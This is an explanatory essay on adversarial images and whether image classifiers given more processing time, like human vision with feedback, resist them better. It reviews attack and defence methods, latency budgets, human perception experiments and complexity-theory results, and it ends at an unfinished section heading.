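# Latency budgets and adversarial images: can slower image classifiers resist what fools fast ones?

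## Adversarial images and the time a classifier is given

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks the best description of it from a fixed list of classes. Photo search uses image classifiers, as do machines that spot defective parts on production lines. Most classifiers are feedforward neural networks, which take the picture as a grid of numbers, pass information once through a fixed series of layers, and output a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. This takes a few milliseconds on a graphics processor.

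In 2013 and 2014, Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-authors showed that a small, carefully chosen change to an input can make a classifier give the wrong answer. In pictures, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Many of the defences that followed changed how the network learns but still classified each picture in a single quick pass. Others spend more time on each picture by processing it repeatedly, cleaning it, taking a vote over many altered copies, or having a model write out its reasoning before classifying it. Whether the extra time adds any resistance depends on how much damage an attacker can do and how much time an application can spare, and both have standard measures.

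### What the attacker may change

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. These range from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

The usual definition of an adversarial image, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give it, starts from an image *x* that a classifier *g* correctly assigns to class *c*. Another image *z* is adversarial for *g* at *x* if

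$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \lVert z - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

For an adversarial image *z*, the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong class, *z* lies within a distance ε of the original, and *z* is still a valid image of *d* numbers. The distance ε is the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, ε caps the change to any one colour value.

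The standard budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker raise or lower each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. Each change is at most about 3% of the scale, which is hard to see. Values near the end of the scale have less room, so a 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so all 3,072 can move by the full 8 at once, each in its own direction. With 17 settings per value, the number of permitted images has about 3,780 digits.

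The budget is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". It leaves out stickers, rotations and changes of lighting. It also stops making sense when it grows too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture plain grey.

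### How an attack finds such an image

Nobody can try all those images, so attackers follow the gradient. A network's loss is a number that is high when the correct class gets a low score. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Add a small random change to the original image, within the budget.
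2. Run the image through the network, compute the loss, and work backwards to find, for each colour value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the valid scale. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the label is wrong.

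As a formula, with θ for the network's weights, *y* for the true class, *S* for the set of allowed changes and Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The function sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the same amount. Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 in their hardest CIFAR-10 test. A red value that starts at 120 and moves up each time reaches 128 after four steps, and the projection keeps it there.

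Each step of an attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, so if a classifier needs a hundred times the computation, each step needs roughly a hundred times as much too. This hinders both attackers and researchers testing whether the defence works. Croce and Hein normally tested CIFAR-10 defences on all 10,000 test images, but used only 1,000 for one defence that required too much computation to test in full.

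### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Suppose a classifier labels 87 of 100 test images correctly, and an attacker working within the budget can alter 41 of those so that it mislabels them. Its clean accuracy is 87% and its robust accuracy is 46%. If the attack misses an adversarial image, the measured robust accuracy is too high, so it is an upper bound on the true one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that such a bound can give a false sense of security.

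The most dependable defence so far has been adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that increases the loss most for a training image *x* with true class *y*, drawn from the data *D*. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even on those worst cases. In practice, the program runs a short PGD attack on each batch of training images (seven steps in their CIFAR-10 work), then updates the weights using the altered images.

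Their adversarially trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. The same architecture trained on unaltered images had scored 95.2% on clean ones, so adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy. It did not slow classification, because all the extra work happens before the network goes into use. The trained network still classifies an image in one pass, as fast as an undefended copy. Any slow design therefore has to do better than a fast network with adversarial training, not just an undefended one.

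For years, published scores were a poor guide to which defences worked. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking, where attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative even though adversarial images still exist. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in 48 cases, and in 13 of them it was lower by more than ten percentage points. It was almost zero for some defences,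 but still 44.0% for an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

AutoAttack became the standard test. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench was using it to score more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack's makers designed it for static defences, whose weights and processing stay fixed after training. Croce and colleagues note that it does not suit defences that run an optimisation on each test image, and that RobustBench excludes these, along with randomised defences. Many slow classifiers are of one of these two kinds. They have no standard score, so the evidence for their robustness depends on how hard someone tried to break each one.

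### Latency, throughput and compute

A "slow" classifier may have high latency, low throughput or high inference compute. Latency is the time from receiving an image to giving its label. Throughput is the number of images a system labels per second. Inference compute is the amount of calculation a trained classifier does per image. People often treat the three as one quantity, but on parallel hardware one can change without a matching change in the others.

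ResNet-50, a widely used feedforward classifier, does 8.2 billion operations per image in the version common in speed tests. *The Design and Implementation of a Scalable DL Benchmarking Platform* (2019) reports that a ResNet-50 took 6.31 milliseconds to process a single image, and processed 1,284.6 images per second in batches of 256, with the hardware working on the images in each batch in parallel. Batching processes more images per second because a single image leaves much of a graphics processor idle.

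Suppose a defence makes 100 slightly altered copies of each image, classifies them all and takes a vote. The program can classify the copies one at a time or in one batch. The rest of this table is calculated from the two measurements.

| Arrangement | Latency | Images labelled per second | Compute per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, one image at a time | 6.3 ms | 158 | 1× |
| One pass, 256 different images per batch | 199 ms | 1,285 | 1× |
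| 100 copies, one after another | 631 ms | 1.6 | 100× |
| 100 copies in one batch | 78 ms at best | 13 at best | 100× |

Processing the copies in a batch takes about an eighth as long as processing them one after another, for the same calculation. If the copies were spread over 100 processors, the vote could finish in little more than the original 6 milliseconds, but it would use no less electricity. The second row shows the opposite trade-off, with very high throughput and modest compute but a wait of a fifth of a second for each image.

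Parallel hardware helps only when parts of the work are independent. A network that loops over an image 100 times must finish each loop before starting the next, so its latency grows with the number of loops no matter how many processors are available. Two defences that use the same amount of compute can therefore have very different chances of meeting a deadline.

Croce and colleagues timed nine defences that do extra computation at test time and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long as the underlying models alone.

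### How much time applications allow

A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. A system that must process each frame before the next arrives has to finish classification and any later steps within that time.

Published limits for other uses come mainly from MLPerf, a set of public speed tests for machine-learning hardware. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) set a limit of 15 milliseconds for ResNet-50 on a server that answers requests arriving at random, and allowed no more than 1% of requests to exceed it. Version 4.0 of the data-centre suite has the same limit, according to *MLPerf Inference* by MLCommons, the consortium that runs the tests. These limits are conventions that the industry agreed on, based on what was feasible and what users would tolerate.

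*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for driving, sends images at a fixed rate, and each answer is due before the next set of sensor readings. The rate is 15 frames per second for finding objects in a flat image and for labelling its regions, which leaves 67 milliseconds per answer, and 12 frames per second for locating objects in three dimensions, which leaves 83. These tasks are harder than plain classification, but the models that perform them use a ResNet-50 as their first stage. The benchmark records the latency that 99.9% of answers meet, so a defence that is usually fast but occasionally very slow scores poorly.

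Shops can wait longer for an image to be classified. In its 2026 round, MLCommons added a task in which a large vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, assigns products to categories using the seller's photo, title and description. The limit for live requests is 12 seconds, and again 1% may exceed it. A program that sorts a stored photo album has no time limit per image.

| Use | Time per image | Passes of a 6.3 ms network that fit, one after another |
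|---|---|---|
| Online image classification | 15 ms | 2 |
| One frame at 30 per second | 33 ms | 5 |
| Driving, objects in a flat image | 67 ms | 10 |
| Driving, objects in three dimensions | 83 ms | 13 |
| Shop products, live requests | 12 s | about 1,900 |
| Stored photo album | none set | no limit |

The last column gives only a rough comparison. Newer chips run ResNet-50 faster than the 2019 measurement, but the flat-image driving tests use frames with about 165 times as many pixels as ResNet-50's usual input. Still, the rows differ enough that a defence that multiplies latency by 40 would be far too slow for the first four and unremarkable in the fifth.

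When the latency limit is loose, compute becomes the constraint. The shop task is modelled on a Shopify system that handles 40 million products a day, or about 460 every second. A defence that needs 100 times the computation would need roughly 100 times the hardware to keep up, even if customers never noticed a delay. Latency limits also reduce how much work the same hardware can do. MLCommons' *Image Classification using ResNet50* tells testers that a server working to the latency limit usually manages around 80% of its unrestricted throughput, and on some systems less than half.

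Cars have some of the tightest latency budgets, and their mistakes can injure people. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of a self-driving car behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. The attack targeted a pair of cameras that estimate distance, not a classifier, and the pattern was not bounded by any ε. Still, the test shows that someone can mislead a camera system from outside the car without touching the software, and a car in traffic can't take 12 seconds for a second look.

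### Fooled by whose images?

To ask whether a slow classifier resists adversarial images is to ask two things at once. Someone might show it images made to fool a fast classifier. This is a transfer attack. Or someone might design images against the slow classifier itself, with full knowledge of its extra processing. This is an adaptive attack. **Resistance to transfer attacks does not imply resistance to adaptive ones.**

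An image is adversarial *for a particular classifier*. PGD on a fast network searches the vast number of images within the perturbation budget and returns one that fools that network. Even if a slow classifier labels that image correctly, other images within the budget may still fool it.

Mądry and colleagues showed how much a network's accuracy on adversarial images can depend on which network the images were made against. They tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on images from three sources, each made with seven steps of PGD. The network scored 86.0% on images made against an ordinarily trained copy, compared with 87.3% on clean images. It scored 64.2% on images made against a separate copy with the same adversarial training, and 50.0% on images made against the network itself, which fell to 45.8% when the attack used 20 steps. All of these networks were equally fast. So if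 a slow classifier scores 86% on images made against an undefended fast one, it has only matched a single-pass network from 2017, and its extra time may have contributed nothing.

Resistance to transferred attacks helps when the attacker can practise on a public model but cannot access the one in use. The protection is lost if the attacker gains access to the slow model or a close copy of it. Researchers who test defences usually assume a stronger attacker. Croce and colleagues, for example, give theirs the classifier's weights and a full description of what it does at test time.

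If no image within the perturbation budget fools a classifier, then no transferred image within that budget can. But an attack on a slow classifier may be weak, and transferred images can then fool the classifier where the direct attack failed. One of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined adds an iterative solver to a fast, adversarially trained network. Its designers had reported 57.8% robust accuracy. Images made against the fast network alone, with a stronger version of PGD, cut that to 52.2%. The fast network without the solver scored 53.9%.

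## What brief viewing shows about human vision

Most people who look at an adversarial photograph of a cat see a cat, perhaps with some odd speckling. Their visual system also differs from a feedforward network. In the brain's object-recognition pathway, signals from the eye pass through a series of areas, but later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area signal each other. Neuroscientists call this recurrent processing, or loosely feedback. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025) notes that every forward connection in this pathway is accompanied by at least one connection of another kind. Feedback takes time, which may be what a fast classifier lacks.

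Written out, the argument runs:

1. Images that fool networks do not fool people who have time to look.
2. The same images do influence people who see them only briefly.
3. Brief viewing cuts off feedback in the brain and leaves something close to a single feedforward pass.
4. So feedback, and the time it needs, make human vision robust, and could do the same for a classifier.

### Sixty-three milliseconds and a mask

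Most of the support for the argument comes from one experiment. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people, who sat 61 centimetres from a fast screen in a dim room. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. The brain keeps responding to a picture after it disappears, and these patterns, called masks, disrupt that response by giving the same neurons something new to process. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". They had more than two seconds to answer, so only their viewing time was tightly limited.

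Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so the team used a transfer attack. They took ten networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and added a simulated retina that blurs each picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. The attack altered each photograph until all ten networks gave the wrong answer. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the standard one for CIFAR-10. Changes of that size are visible on a screen, but the team judged them too small to affect how a person with unlimited time would label the picture.

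Any visible noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy alone would be little evidence that the adversarial pattern itself caused the errors. As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its strength but stopped it lining up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks, neither of which had been used to make the images, on no more than 1.5% of images.

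The team also ran a forced-error condition in which neither button was correct. A participant choosing between cat and dog might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", with a perturbation budget of 40/255. The team recorded which button each participant pressed. In all three groups of pictures, people chose the attack's target class significantly more than half the time, a bias that noise would not produce if it only degraded the picture. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage.

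When the correct answer was available, most participants did worse on adversarial images than on either comparison:

| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on flipped control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Averaged over all trials, the difference from the flipped control was clear for the pets and vegetables and borderline for the spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). So the second premise holds. Adversarial images made for networks influence people who see them briefly, in the direction the attacker chose.

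The influence was small, though. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a later paper with many of the same authors. They estimated that the adversarial images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval). The two test networks scored between 85% and 95% on flipped images and between 6% and 17% on adversarial ones, a loss of more than 70 points. Like the human participants, these networks were shown images made to fool other systems. If a 63-millisecond exposure and a mask had made human vision work like a feedforward network, people should have done about as badly. Either the short exposure left most of people's protection against these images in place, or images made to fool networks transfer poorly to brains for reasons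 that have little to do with time.

### Two explanations for one result

Elsayed and colleagues showed every participant every picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, without varying the exposure systematically. The figure for long viewing comes from an email survey of 13 participants after the experiment, and the paper illustrates it with a single picture, a spider that people often mistook for a snake when they saw it briefly. Otherwise, the researchers judged the pictures themselves and invited readers to look at the printed examples. This was reasonable for showing that the perturbations left the subject of a picture recognisable, but it does not show how errors fall as viewing time grows.

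One result in the paper does look like an effect of time. In the forced-error trials, the bias towards the target class was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones. But the experimenters didn't assign people to answer quickly or slowly. People answer fast when they feel sure, and a perturbation that worked well may have made them sure. Elsayed and colleagues read the pattern this way. Every trial also had the same brief exposure, so people saw no more of the picture before a slow answer than before a quick one.

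The paper offers two explanations for why people who had time to look seemed immune. One is that people may really be more robust when feedback in the brain has time to work, in which case engineers could copy the mechanism. The other is that they may be just as vulnerable to *some* small changes, but attacks on feedforward networks do not find those changes because a brain with its feedback running is too different from those networks. If so, people are like a slow classifier that has only been tested on images made to fool a fast one.

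To learn whether longer viewing protects people or earlier attacks simply failed to transfer to them, a researcher would have to design attacks directly against people who have time to look. The same volunteers would see images for anywhere from tens of milliseconds to several seconds, with the perturbation budget held fixed. If images designed to fool unhurried viewers still did so at the longest exposures, the earlier immunity was only a failure of transfer. If the strongest available attacks worked at 63 milliseconds and failed at three seconds, the extra time would explain the resistance. The attacker would need a substitute for the brain's gradient, such as a network whose answers closely match people's or a search that alters a picture step by step according to what people report seeing. A successful attack would prove that people are vulnerable, but a failed one might only mean that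 the substitute was poor.

### Images that still work when people have time

Nobody has run exactly that experiment, but two papers from 2023 come close to parts of it. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-or-dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. Adversarial images still caused more errors than the control images, 13.5% against 8.9%. That 4.6-point gap is within the range from the laboratory sessions at 63 milliseconds. The comparison is loose because the participants were different people on their own screens and saw only one of the three pairs of classes. Veerabadran and colleagues also acknowledge that a perturbation budget of 32/255 may have covered up details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Even so, their experiment is a better test of long viewing than the email survey.

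The main experiments used smaller image changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one version, one copy was altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, while the original photograph showed neither (an omelette, for example). In three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people chose the network's answer more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. Even changes of 2/255 had a measurable effect.

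A perturbation can bias people's choices without making them mislabel the image. At 2/255, people in the omelette-style experiment gave the answer the attack was designed to produce on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the images gave that answer on 85.3%. When the researchers showed single images at 16/255 and asked what was in them, people made few mistakes. The first premise therefore holds for small perturbations if it means that people still give the right label, but not if it means that people given time to look are insensitive to the perturbation.

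A person who can guess that a machine would call a pattern like television static a robin has not mistaken it for a robin, but research on how people interpret adversarial images has caused some confusion on this point. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines gave to many kinds of adversarial images, including such patterns. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and reflected educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, the agreement fell to near chance.

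The strongest evidence that humans are not immune to adversarial images comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations made using an ordinary ResNet-50 with those made using adversarially trained copies. They recruited 119 people online, showed each image for 200 milliseconds with no mask, and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. They set the perturbation budget by the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the budget was 30 or less, while two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart.

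Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people at any budget in that range. Random changes of size 30 also had little effect, raising the error rate from 11.6% on clean images to 13.4%. But with perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. In a targeted version of the attack, people picked the class the attacker wanted about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing.

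Elsayed and colleagues suggested that attacks on feedforward networks might fail on people who have time to look, because the human visual system has a different architecture. ResNet-50 is a feedforward network, but after a change in its training, its adversarial images transferred to people very well.

Gaziv and colleagues also varied the viewing time, which the 2018 experiment had not. The supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports tests at exposures from 17 to 800 milliseconds with an ℓ2 budget of 20. The share of people's answers that the perturbations disrupted stayed largely stable across these exposures. It rose modestly or not at all at the shortest ones, and people did not recover even when they had 800 milliseconds to examine the picture. The results at short exposures are weaker evidence than they seem,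 because without a mask the brain can keep working on a picture after it disappears. The results at longer exposures are stronger evidence, because if extra time protected people against strong perturbations, some of the benefit should have appeared between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

This is not a clean refutation, for two reasons. First, the budget was large. At this image resolution, changing every colour value by the full 8/255 would produce an ℓ2 change of only about 12, so a budget of 20 or 30 is well beyond the one most classifier tests use. Second, people needed a perturbation about twice as large as the adversarially trained networks did before they made mistakes at the same rate. Gaziv and colleagues' timing test therefore cannot rule out that human vision still has an advantage at small budgets, or that this advantage depends on time.

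It is also hard to decide what counts as a mistake. If nearly everyone who looks at an altered picture of a dog sees a bird, even after most of a second, perhaps it has become a picture of a bird. Elsayed and colleagues treated the answer of a person with no time limit as evidence of what an image shows. By that standard, nobody with enough time can be fooled, so the first premise becomes true almost by definition. Gaziv and colleagues instead counted any departure from the original photograph's label as an error, which is how researchers score classifiers. By that rule, people with time do make errors when the allowed alterations are only a few times larger than usual.

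### What a short exposure does to the brain

The third premise, that brief viewing cuts off feedback, has good support in a weaker form. To find images on which feedback should matter, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) showed 1,320 pictures to two monkeys and 88 people for 100 milliseconds each, and compared their answers with those of AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network from 2012. The monkeys did much better than the network on 266 "challenge" images and about as well on 149 "control" images.

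The team then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the object-recognition pathway. For each image, they measured how soon a simple classifier could identify the object from the neural activity as accurately as the monkeys did. The median was 115 milliseconds after a control image appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge image. Activity began equally early for both kinds of image, so the extra 30 milliseconds came from later processing. AlexNet's internal activity explained 44% of the explainable variance in the early neural response, but less than 20% in the later response. The delay was about the same when the monkeys viewed the images without a task.

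Masks had the effect that a feedback account predicts. Kar and colleagues varied how long a picture stayed on before a mask replaced it, and measured how much worse performance was on challenge images than on control images. They scored performance with d′, a measure of how well a viewer can tell two objects apart, where zero means guessing.

| Picture shown for | 34 ms | 67 ms | 100 ms | 167 ms | 267 ms |
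|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra difficulty of challenge images (d′) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.02 |

The gap was widest at 67 milliseconds, almost exactly the exposure that Elsayed and colleagues used, and had disappeared by 267. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* reports a similar split in people: masks lowered accuracy on hard versions of images but not on easy ones. *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* (2022) describes causal evidence from an experiment in which Kar and DiCarlo switched off part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, an area further along that sends signals back. Performance dropped sharply on late-solved images and hardly at all on early-solved ones.

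So a short, masked exposure hampers late processing. But the argument also depends on the brain working as a feedforward network at 63 milliseconds, and several findings count against that. Feedback between neighbouring areas can be very fast. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) cites delays as short as 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for several exchanges before a mask arrives.

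Shortening the exposure also disrupts the forward sweep. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018) recorded brain activity while people watched very fast streams of pictures. As viewing time fell, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, which the researchers took as a sign of early disruption. Information about the object's category emerged later, apparently because feedback needed longer to compensate for the disrupted first signal. A person who makes a mistake after a 63-millisecond glimpse may therefore be working from a weak first signal, with feedback still running. Classifiers don't have this problem, because a feedforward network receives the whole picture at full quality however fast it runs.

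People also lose little accuracy under severe masking. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) used photographs of everyday objects to compare a mask that arrived after 17 milliseconds with one after 600. In sessions with 31 people, accuracy was about 79% with the early mask and 88% with the late one. Feedback improved accuracy, but people could recognise most of these objects with very little of it.

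If brief viewing made people see somewhat like a feedforward network, their mistakes should become more like a network's as exposure gets shorter. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026) tested this against ten networks by measuring error consistency, the degree to which two observers get the same images wrong beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. People were no more consistent with the networks at short exposures than at long ones. At every exposure, they agreed with each other more than with any network, and with only 17 milliseconds of viewing they already agreed about which undistorted photographs were difficult. The results were essentially the same when only the faster half of the answers was analyzed. The study did not use adversarial images, but its results weaken the idea that human vision is built on a feedforward network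 whose behavior can be seen when time is short.

Researchers disagree on how brief an exposure must be to keep processing mostly feedforward. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) used masked exposures of 50 and 200 milliseconds and treated processing as probably mostly feedforward even at 200. That is hard to reconcile with Kar and colleagues' data, in which masks at 167 milliseconds still hurt performance on challenge images and the late solutions appeared at around 145 milliseconds.

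### From hard images to adversarial ones

Even if feedback explains how the brain recognizes hard images, it may not explain resistance to an attacker, because a system can get better at ordinary hard images and still be open to attack. Kar and colleagues chose their challenge images because AlexNet did badly on them. The images had cluttered scenes, partly hidden objects and odd viewpoints, but nobody had searched for the changes that would most disrupt recognition.

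Kar and colleagues found that feedforward networks with more than 20 layers solved many of the images that AlexNet had failed on, and predicted the late neural responses better. They concluded that extra layers can partly substitute for feedback, since a network that loops several times performs the same sequence of steps as a deeper network without loops. The deeper networks they tested came from the Inception and ResNet families. Elsayed and colleagues built their ten-network ensemble from the same two families, and their attack reduced the accuracy of all ten to zero. The improvement on late-solved images did not protect these kinds of networks against adversarial ones.

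Individual neurons in the brain don't seem especially hard to disturb either. Gaziv and colleagues cite recordings from the monkey visual system in which single sites were about as sensitive to small, well-chosen perturbations as units in the deep layers of adversarially trained networks. If people are more robust overall than these networks, the advantage may come from how the brain combines signals from many neurons, which may or may not involve feedback.

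Longer viewing gives people time to move their eyes as well as time for feedback. The eye sees sharply only in a central region about 5 degrees across, and the pictures in the 2018 experiment spanned 14 degrees, so a single glance took in roughly a tenth of the picture at full sharpness. Sixty-three milliseconds is too short to move the eyes. Someone with several seconds can inspect the ears, the paws and the background in turn, so an effect that shows up only with long viewing might come from these extra looks rather than from feedback.

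Veerabadran and colleagues list other differences between people and artificial networks that are unrelated to speed. People learn from much richer experience than a set of labelled photographs, use vision for many tasks besides naming objects, and represent scenes in three dimensions. Each difference could make a brain more robust on its first pass. They also list feedback, and cite artificial networks with feedback that appeared more robust, but experiments on people have not separated the effect of feedback from the effects of the other differences.

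The brain's timings don't translate directly into a latency budget either. Kar and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 15 milliseconds for each stage of the visual pathway, so the extra 30 milliseconds on challenge images would allow two or three more stages. The graphics processor in the 2019 speed test ran all 50 layers of a ResNet-50 in 6.3 milliseconds. If human vision's only advantage were a few more steps of the right kind, a machine could add them and still answer within a single video frame.

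## Why a slower classifier might be harder to fool, and why it might not

The simplest argument for slower classifiers doesn't depend on the brain. Anything a program can compute in 10 milliseconds it can also compute in 100, if only by finishing early and waiting. A longer latency budget therefore keeps every classifier that met the shorter one and adds others. Write $\mathcal{F}_T$ for the set of classifiers that answer within time *T* on given hardware, and *R*(*f*) for the true robust accuracy of a classifier *f*. Then, for any longer time *T′*,

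$$\mathcal{F}_T \subseteq \mathcal{F}_{T'} \quad\text{and so}\quad \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_T} R(f) \;\le\; \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{T'}} R(f).$$

The best achievable robust accuracy can't fall as the budget grows.

This holds for every task, but the gain may be zero. The inequality also compares the best classifier in each set, and nobody knows how to find either one, so a particular slow design can easily be worse than a particular fast one. The iterative solver that Croce and colleagues tested, which left a fast network slightly less robust, therefore doesn't contradict the inequality. The argument is useful only if we have some idea of how much robustness the extra time could add and whether training can find the classifiers that use it well.

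### Tasks where robustness takes longer

Theorists have proved that the gain is large for some artificial tasks. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives two examples. In the first, each input is a long list of numbers, each either +1 or −1, and each number agrees with the true label 51% of the time. If the list has 100,000 numbers, adding them up gives the right label almost every time, because the correct side leads by about 2,000. But an attacker who may move every number by 0.5 can shift the total by 50,000 and reverse the result. Every other weighted sum is also vulnerable on at least a fixed share of inputs. A classifier that first rounds each number back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely. Robustness here takes only one quick extra step, since a parallel processor can round all the numbers at once.

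In the second task, each input holds a string of random bits and one extra number. The label is a function *g* of the bits, and predicting *g* noticeably better than chance takes time exponential in the length of the string. The extra number also reveals the label, but only through a weak signal. Without an attacker, a fast classifier can read that number and always be right. If an attacker can change the input enough to erase the signal, the classifier has to compute *g* from the bits, which only an extremely slow classifier can do.

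Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature. A milder version needs only a *g* that is too hard for current networks. In photographs, the easy feature might be a fur texture that identifies a cat immediately but that small changes can erase, leaving the classifier to rely on the animal's shape. The theorem does not show that recognising shape takes more computation than recognising texture.

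Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan extended the idea in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019). Their tasks also have fast classifiers that work on clean inputs, but the only classifiers that resist attack are slow. The basic version of the result needs no unproven assumption from cryptography. Their definition of "fast" is very coarse, and treats a network and a copy that loops 100 times as equally efficient. But they note that the result also works for finer limits, as long as some function is hard on average for the faster class of programs and computable by the slower one. There are therefore tasks where a modest increase in the time limit makes a robust classifier possible. It is unknown whether labelling photographs is such a task.

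### Slow to learn or slow to run

Even if robust classifiers are hard to obtain, they may not need to be slow. Degwekar and colleagues sort classification tasks into five "worlds", using a scheme that began in earlier papers. The last column of this table applies the scheme to latency.

| World | Situation | Would more time per image help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No robust classifier exists | No |
| 2 | Robust classifiers exist, but all are slow to run | Yes |
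| 3 | A fast one exists, but learning it takes far more examples | Not needed; more data would help |
| 4 | A fast one exists and the data suffice, but finding it takes too much computation | Not needed; better or longer training might help |
| 5 | A fast one exists and an efficient training method can find it | Not needed |

Only World 2 supports the case for slowness. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018), a well-known paper, belongs to World 4. It constructs a task with two classes of points in a high-dimensional space, where a simple linear rule separates the classes on clean data. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples is enough in principle to identify it. But a learning algorithm that works only from averages over the data, as gradient-based training does, needs exponentially many averages to find it. This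 is because the classes differ clearly in a hidden subspace, but many of their statistics there resemble those of the same bell curve. Photographs were not constructed to have such a subspace, and the result concerns training time, not latency.

Degwekar and colleagues doubt that photographs belong in World 4. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task yields a one-way function, a building block of cryptography that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. They would be surprised if natural image tasks yielded one, so they suggest that researchers may not have found the right training method yet. This argument doesn't rule out World 2, because it applies only to tasks that have an efficient robust classifier.

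### A bigger network is not necessarily a slower one

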